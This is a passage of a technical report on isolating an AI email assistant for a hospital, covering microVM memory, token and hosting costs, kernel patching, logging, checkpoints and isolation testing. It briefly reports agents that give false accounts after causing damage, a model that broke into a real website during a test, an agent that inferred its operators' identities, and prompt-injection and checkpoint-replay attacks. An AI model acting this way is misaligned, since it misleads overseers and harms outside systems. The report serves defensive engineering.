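DeepSeek has stably run at least 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on a single server. Huang and colleagues present these as levels the platform has reached, not as hard limits. On one sampled day, the highest counts were 524 microVMs and 1,048 containers.

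One group of about 160 servers has roughly 250 TB of memory, or about 1.56 TB per server. Dividing the memory by the number of sandboxes gives a rough estimate of the memory per sandbox.

| Basis | Sandboxes per server | Memory available for each |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reported number of microVMs | 800 | 1.95 GB |
| Highest reported number of containers | 3,200 | 0.49 GB |
| All 160 servers at peak, about 380,000 sandboxes of mixed types | 2,375 | 0.66 GB |

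These figures are upper limits on average memory use, since the total includes free memory and memory used by the host's own software. The servers that reached the record numbers may also have had more or less memory than average.

DeepSeek uses containers mainly for programming tasks, and microVMs for security work and for operating a computer through its screen, so the programs inside them differ. Its containers also run inside larger virtual machines. For both reasons, the fourfold difference in memory does not show how much more memory a microVM needs than a container.

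Some of this density comes from sharing memory. In a test with real agent tasks, letting microVMs on the same server share one copy of cached files reduced peak memory use by 40.2%. A separate mechanism that reclaims memory the guest has stopped using for the host reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2% but hardly changed the peak. Shared memory pages create a timing side channel, much as shared processor caches do, so a high-security deployment should share them only between components that are allowed to learn about each other's activity.

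Reserving processor cores similarly reduces how much work a server can do. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a server that reserves each sandbox's full processor and memory allocation with one that lends idle capacity to other sandboxes. With lending, the server completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour, with little effect on how long each call took. In one set of runs with strict reservation, the server used only 23% of its processor capacity on average.

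Strict reservation also limits how much information can leak between neighbouring workloads through a shared core. The hospital runs only a handful of sandboxes, so this protection requires little extra hardware. A company that runs thousands could need several times as many servers, and might prefer to reserve cores only for components that handle secrets.

### Getting idle memory back

The host cannot easily determine which parts of a guest's memory are still useful, but the harness can detect when it is about to wait and when a tool has finished. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) passes this information to the host. It keeps the harness's memory in one region and gives each tool its own. While the harness waits for the model, the host can move the harness's region to disk, then bring it back when the reply is due. When a tool ends, the host discards that tool's whole region.

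Wu and colleagues replayed one recorded run of each of six tasks on three programming agents:

| Agent | Reduction in memory held over the run | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

The reductions exclude memory that was already in use when each replay began, so the saving on a whole virtual machine would be smaller. Six tasks are also a small sample.

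Moving the harness's memory to disk puts the conversation there, including any patient data, so the disk area needs encryption. Tide also changes Firecracker and adds a channel for the guest to send requests to the host, which gives an attacker inside the guest more code to exploit.

Deleting an idle sandbox and recreating it later frees even more memory. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping sandboxes was faster with one agent, but with 20 agents the idle sandboxes filled the memory and the advantage disappeared. Their system saves everything the next step needs before it deletes a sandbox.

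During long waits, DeepSeek saves a microVM's memory as a snapshot, stops the machine and restores it when the next request arrives. AWS offers something similar in Lambda MicroVMs, charging for snapshots but not for computing while a machine is suspended.

The hospital needs none of these mechanisms. Its code runner, reader and actor stop at the end of each case for security reasons, which also frees their memory. If a nurse must approve a reply, the credential proxy holds the text, so the actor does not have to wait.

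### How a reader changes the number of tokens

A reader adds one model call, which processes the reader's own instructions and the full text of the message. It also keeps the message out of the actor's input, which can save many tokens because the harness normally resends the whole input with every model call.

Let s be the length of the reader's instructions, e the length of the message, f the length of the fields that the reader returns, and k the number of calls the actor makes. If the actor's own instructions stay the same, the change in input tokens is

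s + e − k(e − f).

The reader adds s + f tokens when there is one actor call, but it can reduce the total number of tokens when there are more. The table applies this to one email to the hospital. The token counts are assumptions, which a real hospital should replace with counts from its own mail.

| Tokens for one message | Single agent | Reader | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
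| Message and converted attachment | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Fields from the reader | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Selected fields of the patient's record | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Number of model calls | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total input over all calls | 7,600 | 2,500 | 4,640 |
| Total output over all calls | 700 | 100 | 700 |

In its first call, the single agent reads the instructions and the message and writes a 100-token request for the record. Its second call includes all of that plus the 500-token record. The actor makes the same two calls without the message. Together, the reader and the actor use 7,140 input tokens, slightly fewer than the single agent, but 100 more output tokens.

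At the reply times Maiti reports, the reader would still add a delay of half a second to three seconds. With the time needed to start three microVMs, the patient's answer would arrive up to about three and a half seconds later. That delay does not matter for email but would be noticeable in a telephone conversation.

### Measured token use

Most separated designs that researchers have tested cost considerably more than this estimate. The table includes the bug-fixing agent of Hu and colleagues, whose reader sends short hints, and the computer-use agent from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, whose actor sees a partly masked screen. The figures for CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that tracks where values come from, are from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

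| Design and task | Use compared with an undefended agent | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, bug fixing | About 2 times | Cost in dollars per bug |
| CaMeL, office and banking tasks | 2.82 times the input and 2.73 times the output | Tokens for the median task |
| Masked screen, computer use | 7.5 times | The actor's tokens per successful task |
| Masked screen, computer use, with caching | 4.2 times | The same tokens at cached prices |

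The two sides communicate more often in these agents than in the hospital's, where the reader sends one message and stops. The reader that sends hints reads the actor's growing history at each step, so two models process much of the same text.

The agent with the masked screen also needs long instructions that explain, with examples, how to question the reader and get a value approved. These fixed instructions and the tool descriptions account for about 73% of the actor's tokens. Not counting them, the actor uses 2.1 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The reader uses about 9,600 tokens per successful task, compared with the actor's 580,000. Training a model to work in this way might make most of the instructions unnecessary, but nobody has yet shown this.

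Extra checks can cost more than the split itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a set of test runs cost $5.40 with a CaMeL-style agent and $11.57 with an added check against the structure of the web page. Neither figure includes the cost of running the reader, which ran on the researchers' own hardware.

Delay follows a similar pattern. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that examines why an agent makes each tool call. The defence roughly tripled the running time, to between 32 and 41 seconds, but still added far less delay than the slowest isolation-based designs in the same comparison. Simpler separation can add much less delay. IsolateGPT, for example, adds less than 30% to the response time for most queries.

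### Lowering the model bill

Running the reader on a smaller model than the actor can save a lot of money. In October 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol. It charged $0.10 and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, one twentieth as much. A hospital saves more on longer messages, because only the small model reads them. A smaller model may be easier to fool, but the design assumes that an attacker can take over the reader. The hospital should still check how often the small model reports a wrong date in ordinary mail.

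Caching reduces costs when many requests begin with the same text, because the provider stores the processed text and charges less to reuse it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* assumes that writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it costs 0.1 times. At those prices, using the same text twice costs 1.35 times the normal price of a single use, instead of 2 times, so caching is cheaper from the second use onwards.

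Cached text can be reused only if the next request repeats it exactly and arrives before the provider deletes it. The harness should therefore put the fixed instructions first and case-specific text after them. The reader and the actor should still have separate caches.

Ordinary software can replace some model calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using parsers to extract values from text in a known format, and reusing plans that the operator knows to be safe. In internal tests, the two measures together reduced token use and delay by up to 50%.

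In the hospital, the credential proxy can determine from the type of request which fields of the record the actor needs. If it supplies them at the start, the actor can write its reply in one model call instead of two. This removes about as much delay as the reader adds.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also suggests putting many similar items, such as 100 receipts, into one prompt for the reader. The operator then pays for the instructions once per batch instead of once per item, but loses the protection of using a new reader for each item. Operators should therefore combine items only if they come from the same sender or if a wrong answer about any of them would do little harm.

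### A monthly budget for the hospital

The budget compares three designs for 6,000 messages a month, with the token counts above and no caching:

- **One container.** The single agent runs in a container on a rented virtual machine with 4 GB of memory.
- **MicroVMs.** Each of the seven components has a microVM with 2 GB. The credential proxy, the log and the two egress proxies run all month. The code runner, the reader and the actor each run for 30 seconds per message.
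- **Dedicated instances.** Each component has its own rented virtual machine with 4 GB, which runs all month and does nothing else. The code runner opens each attachment in a new gVisor container.

The 2 GB for a microVM is the rounded figure from DeepSeek's servers and is probably more than a small proxy needs. The single agent and the actor use GPT-6 Sol, and the reader uses GPT-6 Luna. Both models are priced at the October 2026 list prices that Li and colleagues collected for their sandbox study.

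Machine prices vary with the provider, the region and the length of the contract. The table assumes a hypothetical price of one cent per hour for each gigabyte of memory, which includes a share of a processor. Storage, data transfer and staff time are extra.

| Design | Model use | Memory over the month | Machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One container | $133 | 2,880 GB-hours | $29 | $162 |
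| MicroVMs | $99 | 6,060 GB-hours | $61 | $160 |
| Dedicated instances | $99 | 20,160 GB-hours | $202 | $301 |

Splitting the assistant across microVMs costs about the same as leaving it in one container, because the reader's cheaper model saves about as much as the extra memory costs. If the hospital used GPT-6 Sol for the reader as well, the model bill would be $134 and the total for microVMs would rise to $194. Dedicated instances cost $139 more than the single container, or about 2.3 cents per message.

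Model use is the largest cost in the single-container design and, at the assumed price, in the microVM design. On dedicated instances, the largest cost is memory, most of which is idle. In the microVM design, the four microVMs that run all month account for 5,760 of the 6,060 GB-hours, and the other three, which start for each message, account for 300. Starting these three adds about one cent a month to the bill. On dedicated instances, even 20 extra seconds of file handling per attachment would not change the bill, because the hospital pays for that time anyway.

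Whether model use is the largest cost depends on the machine price. For one container, it is the largest unless memory costs more than 4.6 cents per GB-hour. For microVMs, the threshold is only 1.6 cents, which a service that charges by the second may well exceed. On dedicated instances, machines cost more than model use at any price above half a cent.

Splitting the agent compares better on cost at higher volumes, because model use grows with every message while the machines that run all month cost the same. With 1,000 messages a day instead of 200, one container would cost $695 a month, microVMs $570 and dedicated instances $699. A more expensive model has almost the same effect. Claude Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, so using it for the single agent and the actor would bring the dedicated instances to about the same total as the single container.

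The cheapest way to reduce the model bill is to give the actor the record fields at the start. The actor would then make one call with 2,520 input and 600 output tokens, which would cut the model bill for either split design from $99 to about $68. If the actor kept making two calls, caching within each case would lower its input cost by about 30%.

As model prices fall, hardware makes up a larger share of the total cost. Among models that solve at least half of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the cheapest released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens in October 2026, while the cheapest released in July 2026 cost 11 cents. Li and colleagues found that processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost of programming agents that used GPT-6 Sol, but 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. The hospital's agents do less work outside the model than programming agents,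 so its shares will differ, but cheap models will make idle components a larger part of its bill too.

All of these estimates assume that the hospital may send patient data to an outside provider. If it has to run its own models, the reader and the actor each need a model server, so two graphics processors would have to run all month. They would match the $99 model bill only if each cost less than seven cents an hour, far below the usual price of such hardware. The graphics processors would then account for most of the budget in every design, and the other boundaries would add little.

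## Keeping an isolated deployment running

The monthly budget did not include the labor of keeping the hospital's seven components working. If updating and checking them takes two hours a week at $60 an hour, that adds about $520 a month, more than three times the $160 for models and machines in the microVM design.

### Building and updating images

Each component starts from an image, a file that contains its programs and system software. The two egress proxies can share one, so the hospital needs six images. An image does not change after staff build it, so it lacks every security fix released later. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) examined images from Docker's public library. Those updated within the past year had a median of 414 known vulnerabilities, and older ones had a median of 1,085. Most of the severe vulnerabilities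 were in operating-system packages. A small component may never use many of these packages, and leaving them out of the image saves work later.

Organisations often neglect this job. *Closing the Gap* (2026) studied one company's Dockerfiles, the instructions from which Docker builds images. Half of them had not changed for at least 838 days, and 81.7% ran their programs as root, the administrator account. An old Dockerfile can still produce a current image if someone rebuilds the image and the build fetches the latest packages. But a new package can break the document converter. The hospital could rebuild all six images every week, run some sample emails through them, and keep the previous set in case the new one fails.

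Moving a component from a container to a microVM requires several changes. Fedora Magazine describes how to run programming agents in microVMs with Podman, a program similar to Docker. The default memory is too small for an agent. The microVM also ignores the user account named in the image and starts as root, so the start-up script has to switch to an ordinary account. The article's example stores the agent's login credentials between sessions so that the user doesn't have to log in again, but a high-security deployment should keep them outside the microVM.

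### Patching several kernels

Containers share the host's kernel, so one update covers them all. With seven microVMs, the hospital has seven guest kernels as well as the host's. The guests can all start from the same kernel file, so staff have to test only one new version.

| Software with the flaw | How to install the fix | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | Replace the kernel file and restart the guests | The proxies and the log, briefly |
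| gVisor | Replace the program; the next reader uses it | Nothing |
| Firecracker and its jailer | Replace both and restart the microVMs | The proxies and the log, briefly |
| Host's kernel, including KVM | Install it and restart the server | Everything on that server |

AWS releases a new jailer with every version of Firecracker, so staff should update the two together. An organisation that runs a modified copy of Firecracker has to add each fix itself, as AWS pointed out when it fixed the April 2026 flaw.

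Staff also have to patch the right kernel. Januscape, a KVM flaw that became public on 6 July 2026, let a guest attack its host through nested virtualisation. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, explains that the fix belongs in the host's kernel, so updating only the guests would have left the host vulnerable.

A fix may not be ready when a vulnerability becomes public. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) reports that no patched version of Talos, a Linux system for Kubernetes servers, existed when Januscape and a working exploit became public. Operators' only option was to turn off nested virtualisation. Arnold's instructions for doing this on Ubuntu began with stopping every virtual machine on the host.

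The KVM flaw on AMD processors in November caused a similar wait. Linux developers released corrected kernels on 17 November. Eight days later Debian 13 had the fix, but Debian 12 and four Ubuntu releases did not, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*.

Running separate kernels means more updates but probably fewer urgent ones. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries dated between 18 May and 7 July 2026, about one every six days. Attack code was public for all nine, and attackers were already using two. Only one, Januscape, was in KVM. For each of the other eight, an operator running hostile code in containers on a shared kernel would have had to consider an urgent restart, while one running it only in microVMs could usually have waited for the next weekly update.

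In July, the Linux kernel team published 432 vulnerabilities in two days, so reading every kernel bulletin is no longer realistic. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that Jan Schaumann of Akamai, a network company, suggested updating all machines weekly or concentrating on critical flaws. The count exaggerates the danger, because almost any bug fix that affects security or availability can receive a vulnerability number. Weekly updates would suit the hospital, which has few machines, better than a large company with lengthy tests and contracts that restrict changes.

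Buyers of a finished sandbox depend on its supplier for all this. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) found that how soon a fix reaches users depends mostly on which version of the underlying software the supplier includes, and much less on how fast that software's developers work. Arrakis, a microVM product, stayed on a fixed old version, while Daytona, a container product with a weaker boundary, was up to date.

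### Tracing one task across the components

Suppose a patient complains that the assistant told her to start fasting a day late. With a single agent, staff would look in one log, but in the split design the code runner may have misread an attachment, the reader may have chosen the wrong date, or the actor may have ignored the correct date.

The credential proxy should give each case a number, and the software that starts the containers should attach that number to every log entry. A compromised component then cannot log its actions under another case's number. The log should also include the request type and date that the reader chose, because running the model again may give a different answer. Staff can compare these with the stored email and the reply. If the email mentions 14 March and the log shows 15 March, the error happened before the actor started.

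An agent's own account is a poor substitute for such a record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports of damage or demonstrated attacks that described the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

Isolation also hides activity from a company's security software, which can observe Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process. Administrators can export event logs to help reconstruct an incident, but these may come too late to stop it, so Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for this lack of visibility.

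The hospital could run monitoring software inside each guest, but an attacker who controls the guest can switch it off or falsify its reports. Records from the proxies are more trustworthy because they come from outside the guest. The code runner has no proxy, and giving it a connection for monitoring would open a new route for an attacker. The hospital should accept limited monitoring of the code runner and delete the microVM after each attachment.

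### When a virtual machine fails to start

Anthropic moved Cowork's control loop out of the virtual machine because the whole product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Now Claude can still respond after such a failure and help the user find the fault.

A flaw in the loop's software could now expose the user's computer directly. Anthropic judged the loss of security small because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That judgement is reasonable for hostile code, as long as the loop cannot run the same code outside the virtual machine.

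Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some had to run outside it anyway because they needed local programs such as databases.

This second change probably gave up more protection, because the virtual machine no longer restricts the tool servers. If an injected instruction makes Claude call one, the server acts with whatever rights it has on the user's computer. Anthropic accepted this because its Claude Desktop app already worked the same way. It treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. They should review a tool server as carefully as any program that can read an employee's files.

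The hospital needs a similar plan for its code runner. If the microVM fails to start, the credential proxy should send the message to a member of staff and continue with messages that have no attachments. It should never have another component open the file. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox when the sandbox cannot start, which would be dangerous here.

### Checkpoints and rollback

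Throwing an environment away is practical only if starting again loses little work. The hospital's cases take seconds, but a programming agent may spend hours installing packages and starting programs. A checkpoint saves the state of a sandbox, and a rollback restores it.

Files and running programs have to be restored to the same point. If only the files are restored, a program may still hold text in memory that is no longer on the disk. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, interrupted agents once during each task. On command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation recovered 8–13% of cases correctly, and restoring the files as well raised this to 28–42%. Crab also restores running programs when necessary. It recovered every task and added at most 1.9% to the time of an uninterrupted run. More than 75% of the agents' turns changed nothing needed for recovery, so Crab could skip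 most checkpoints.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made the operation much faster by saving only what had changed. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes, puts an empty layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process in memory. A rollback switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. The table gives average times on recorded programming tasks for DeltaBox and two systems that save the state of a whole virtual machine.

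| System | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox takes checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, so the agent loses no time. If the frozen copy is no longer in memory, a rollback takes 9.29 ms.

DeltaBox gets part of this speed by restoring programs inside a virtual machine that keeps running, so an attacker who had taken over the guest's kernel would still control it after the rollback. DeltaBox is well suited to undoing an agent's mistakes, but after a suspected compromise the operator should delete the virtual machine and start from a checkpoint made before any untrusted input arrived.

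Checkpoints can also preserve secrets. According to the documentation of Crabbox, a tool for running commands on rented machines, a checkpoint of a whole disk includes any credentials stored there. Crabbox's snapshots of Cloudflare containers expire 30 days after they are created or last used, and users cannot delete them sooner. An operator whose password is saved in one has to change that password.

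Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint cannot undo a payment or recall an email. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then contacts a confirmation service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent, and the software restores it to a point before the payment. The agent then pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the second payment as a separate transaction. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored runs produced a second payment, while ten runs without a checkpoint produced none.

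An agent restored from a checkpoint may also regain a single-use approval it has already used. In both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts, the approval worked again when the server checked only its signature. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected the reused ones. The hospital's credential proxy should keep such a list outside every checkpoint, so that a restored actor cannot use the same approval to send a second reply.

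### Users whose tools stop working

An agent in a sandbox may lose access to files, programs and network connections that its user normally has. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of programming agents. Of these, 38.2% used a sandbox or similar isolation, and another 10.3% had stopped using one. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set everything up again, eight about network connections, and seven about sharing files. Most of those who had never used a sandbox had never considered it. The respondents were mostly engineers, a third of them in security, so use among programmers in general is probably lower.

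Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, and compared it with four others in 23 tests. Each test checked whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do a task, such as opening a network port while running or keeping installed packages after a restart.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Set-up (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
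| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis was both SideKernel's developer and the only tester, and every test counted equally. The totals are therefore a rough guide to convenience and of little use for judging security. Some of the convenient features also add risk. SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with the agent, which can change or delete anything in it. It also makes any port the agent opens available on the user's computer, where a malicious agent could offer a harmful service. When the user switches off the network, SideKernel still allows connections to the domain of Anthropic's model service, through which files left Cowork.

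Only Docker Sandboxes passed the test for showing which outside hosts the agent had contacted. In a high-security deployment, passing that one test may matter more than passing several of the file-sharing tests.

Users get fewer interruptions in return. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to answer 50 prompts a day would answer about eight. This is a large gain for someone who supervises an agent all day, although the figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The hospital's assistant never asked users for permission, so its staff get no such relief and mostly notice the extra messages it passes to them.

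Zhong and colleagues also reduced interruptions with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking about each one. YoloFS still asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed less attention from users.

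### How exceptions weaken a boundary

When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, many programming agents offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox poorly suited to the work was a factor in 41 of their 290 reports, and automatic approval was a factor in 80. In one case, a user of the programming agent Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These reports come from people who had a problem or found a flaw, so they cannot be used to estimate how often loosening a protection leads to harm.

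A permanent exception can be much broader than the request that prompted it. In an example from the same study, Codex requests permission to change one word in one file and offers not to ask again about that editing command. A user who accepts may also be approving later edits to different files.

The hospital's staff could make a similar mistake. If the code runner lacks a font, a technician might give it a network card to download one. The conversion then works, so nobody has a reason to remove the card. But a hostile attachment can now use it to send data out or attack the host's network code. Adding the font to the code runner's image would solve the problem without weakening the boundary.

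An operator can detect such changes by keeping the approved configuration in a file and having software outside the deployment compare the running system with it every day. Any additional shared folder, network card, allowed domain or administrator right should raise an alert. Each approved exception needs an owner, a reason and an end date, and on that date the software removes the exception.

Blocked attempts are also worth watching. If one routine task causes many of them, staff should fix the problem before somebody works around the restriction. If they suddenly stop, someone may have loosened a rule. YoloFS records both blocked accesses and changes to its rules, so a reviewer can connect the two.

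Individual users should not be able to make certain exceptions. Anthropic lets companies restrict which folders employees may share with Cowork, which prevents someone in a hurry from sharing a whole home directory. Administrators also make mistakes, and Rashidi found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the reviewed papers addressed errors by the person who writes the rules. A second person should therefore approve any change that gives a component more access.

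## Testing the isolation and judging the risk that remains

A configuration file can describe every boundary correctly while the running system lacks one of them. Before the hospital's assistant receives its first real message, somebody who did not build it should test it in five steps:

1. Compare the running configuration with the design.
2. From inside each component, try to reach the files, hosts and credentials that the design forbids.
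3. Plant marked data and check that it never appears outside.
4. Send hostile documents to the reader and inspect what the actor receives.
5. Rehearse revoking the credentials and rebuilding the components.

The hospital should repeat the first four steps whenever it changes an image or a rule. A rehearsal takes more staff time, so twice a year is probably realistic.

### Comparing the running system with the design

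SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test of an OpenAI model by Irregular, a company that evaluates how well models can hack. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the test environment could reach the public internet. An invented target had the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. Anthropic later searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

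The reviewer should therefore read the settings from the running system, not from the files that started it. For the hospital, the reviewer would list each component's network cards, shared folders, administrator rights, allowed hosts and container runtime. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also used such models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes.

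SC Media's column recommends recording the configuration used in every test run. The hospital can also store a configuration version with each case number. If staff discover in March that a proxy rule has been wrong since January, they can use these versions to list the affected patients.

### Testing from inside each component

The reviewer starts a copy of each component with invented patient data and runs a test program inside it.

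| Component | Attempts that must fail | Action that must work |
|---|---|---|
| Code runner | Finding a network card, opening `/srv/keys/mail-token`, finding the previous attachment | Returning the text of a sample PDF |
| Reader | Looking up a host name, contacting the actor's machine, uploading a file to the model provider | One model call through its egress proxy |
| Actor | Fetching a second record, sending a second reply, writing to another address, using an expired token | Fetching one record and submitting one reply |
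| Egress proxies | Contacting the database or the other model server | Forwarding a model call |
| Credential proxy | Reading or changing log entries | Adding a log entry |

The last column guards against a misleading pass. A connection may fail because the test program is broken, and the reviewer can rule this out only by showing that a permitted action succeeds.

A fixed list covers only the routes its author thought of. The reviewer can look for others by giving a capable agent several hours inside a component and telling it to get out. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. The reviewer's agent could attack whatever it reaches, so the test copy needs its own server with no route to the hospital's network.

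AISI also ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox to see what it could learn there. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An attacker could use such details to write a convincing message to the hospital's staff. The reviewer should therefore look for host names, old timestamps and names in file paths, even if none of them is secret.

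### Planting marked data

The hospital can add 20 fictional patients to its database and give each an invented medicine that appears nowhere else. The reviewer then processes a few hundred test messages and searches outgoing mail, proxy records, name lookups and staff tickets for the medicines' names. A patient's medicine may appear in the actor's model calls if the request requires it, but it should never appear in the reader's traffic or in another patient's reply.

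The reviewer should also test the search by deliberately sending out one marked word and confirming that the search finds it.

An attacker can hide a stolen record from the search by encoding it, so a clean result rules out only careless leaks. A false password is harder to get around, because the attacker has to enter it unchanged to log in. The hospital could leave one in the code runner's file system and have the database raise an alarm if anyone tries it. The code runner has no network, so a login attempt with that password would be strong evidence of an escape. The false password can stay in place after the acceptance test.

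### Sending hostile documents to the reader

A test that records only whether an attack succeeded can miss a weak boundary. In Cheng and Tsao's email experiment, no attack succeeded against the full design, yet injected content reached most of the summaries. The reviewer should therefore save every message the actor receives. In the hospital, each message must be one of the 2,920 permitted combinations of request type and date, and a single exception means the test has failed. A permitted date or request type can still be the wrong one, and no format check can catch that, so the reviewer should count these errors separately.

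The test documents should cover every goal an attacker might have. When Cheng and Tsao gave a single agent structured output without splitting it, 4.0% of attacks worked in the simplest scenario, compared with 28.3% when the attacker was trying to steal budget figures.

The reviewer should then replace the reader with a small program that sends the worst messages its author can devise, such as long texts, extra fields, impossible dates and thousands of repeats. This tests the boundary without first having to fool a model. The result stays useful when attackers find better injections, because the test already assumes they control the reader.

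### Scoring the hospital with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

"Sandboxed" can mean anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a common scale with seven layers. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026, pending review by other engineers. The project's scoring document, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives each layer a strength from 0 to 4:

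- **0:** nothing enforces the restriction.
- **1:** the program inside can ignore it, as with a proxy setting that software is free to disregard.
- **2:** separate software enforces it, and an operator can change it from outside.
- **3:** the kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- **4:** the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox, or the processor's hardware enforces the limit.

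A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can set the rule. The table uses only the strength score. It compares the three components that handle patients' text with the original single agent, assuming the agent runs in an ordinary container with memory limits and a proxy that restricts which destinations it can reach.

| Layer | Single agent | Code runner | Reader | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
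| 1. Separation from the host | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Limits on memory, processor and time | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Files | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Network | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6. Control of actions | 0 | Not covered | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Records of activity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These are design scores, which the acceptance test still has to confirm. The reader and the actor start with fresh files for each case, which would normally earn a 4, but they get a 3 because a layer that depends on the separation from the host cannot score higher than that separation. Their credentials can score 4 because the keys are in external proxies.

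The virtual machines around the readers and the actors would score 4 for separating them from the rest of the hospital. The 3 in the first row is for the weaker barrier between one case and the next.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, lists namespaces among the mechanisms that qualify for a score of 3. However, the scoring document gives a 2 to a container with only namespaces and resource limits, and requires a system-call filter or something similar for a 3. A buyer comparing two scores should check which interpretation each supplier used.

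When two products surround the same agent, the taxonomy uses the higher of their scores for each layer. E2B, a hosted microVM service, gets 4 for separation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its secrets. Adding the policy tool Warden raises the credentials score to 2. The hospital cannot combine its columns like this, because the code runner's lack of a network card does not protect the actor.

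The taxonomy also derives a rating for each of seven threats. It counts data theft as "addressed" if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The single agent fails because it holds its own passwords. If the hospital moved these to an outside proxy without restricting what the agent could request, the credentials score would rise to 4 and the rating would change to "addressed". But a hostile email could still make the agent fetch all 200,000 records and mail them out. The scores help find missing layers, but they do not measure how much an attacker could take.

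The project has scored 26 products, and according to TechRadar, it inferred nearly every entry from documentation. A test program, ast-probe, can check some claims from inside a sandbox. It sometimes misidentifies a virtual machine as an unprotected process, cannot detect logging outside the sandbox, and gives no credentials score if it finds no secrets to test. It would therefore underrate parts of the hospital's design, and the hospital still needs its own tests.

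TechRadar identifies two gaps in the scale. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, and the score for records does not depend on how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

### Why two safeguards can fail together

Suppose an attacker takes control of the reader and its software with probability p in a year, and the boundary between the reader and the actor fails with probability q. The probability that both happen is p multiplied by the probability that the boundary fails once the attacker controls the reader. This equals p × q only if the two events are independent.

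A shared cause can make that second probability much higher. Let c be the probability of an event that defeats both safeguards at once, and suppose that they otherwise fail independently. If p and q stay the same overall, then

probability that both fail = c + (p − c)(q − c) ÷ (1 − c).

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They assume that p is 20% and q is 10%.

| Shared cause | c | Probability that both fail in a year |
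|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0% |
| Both safeguards depend on one kernel, and it has a flaw | 1% | 2.7% |
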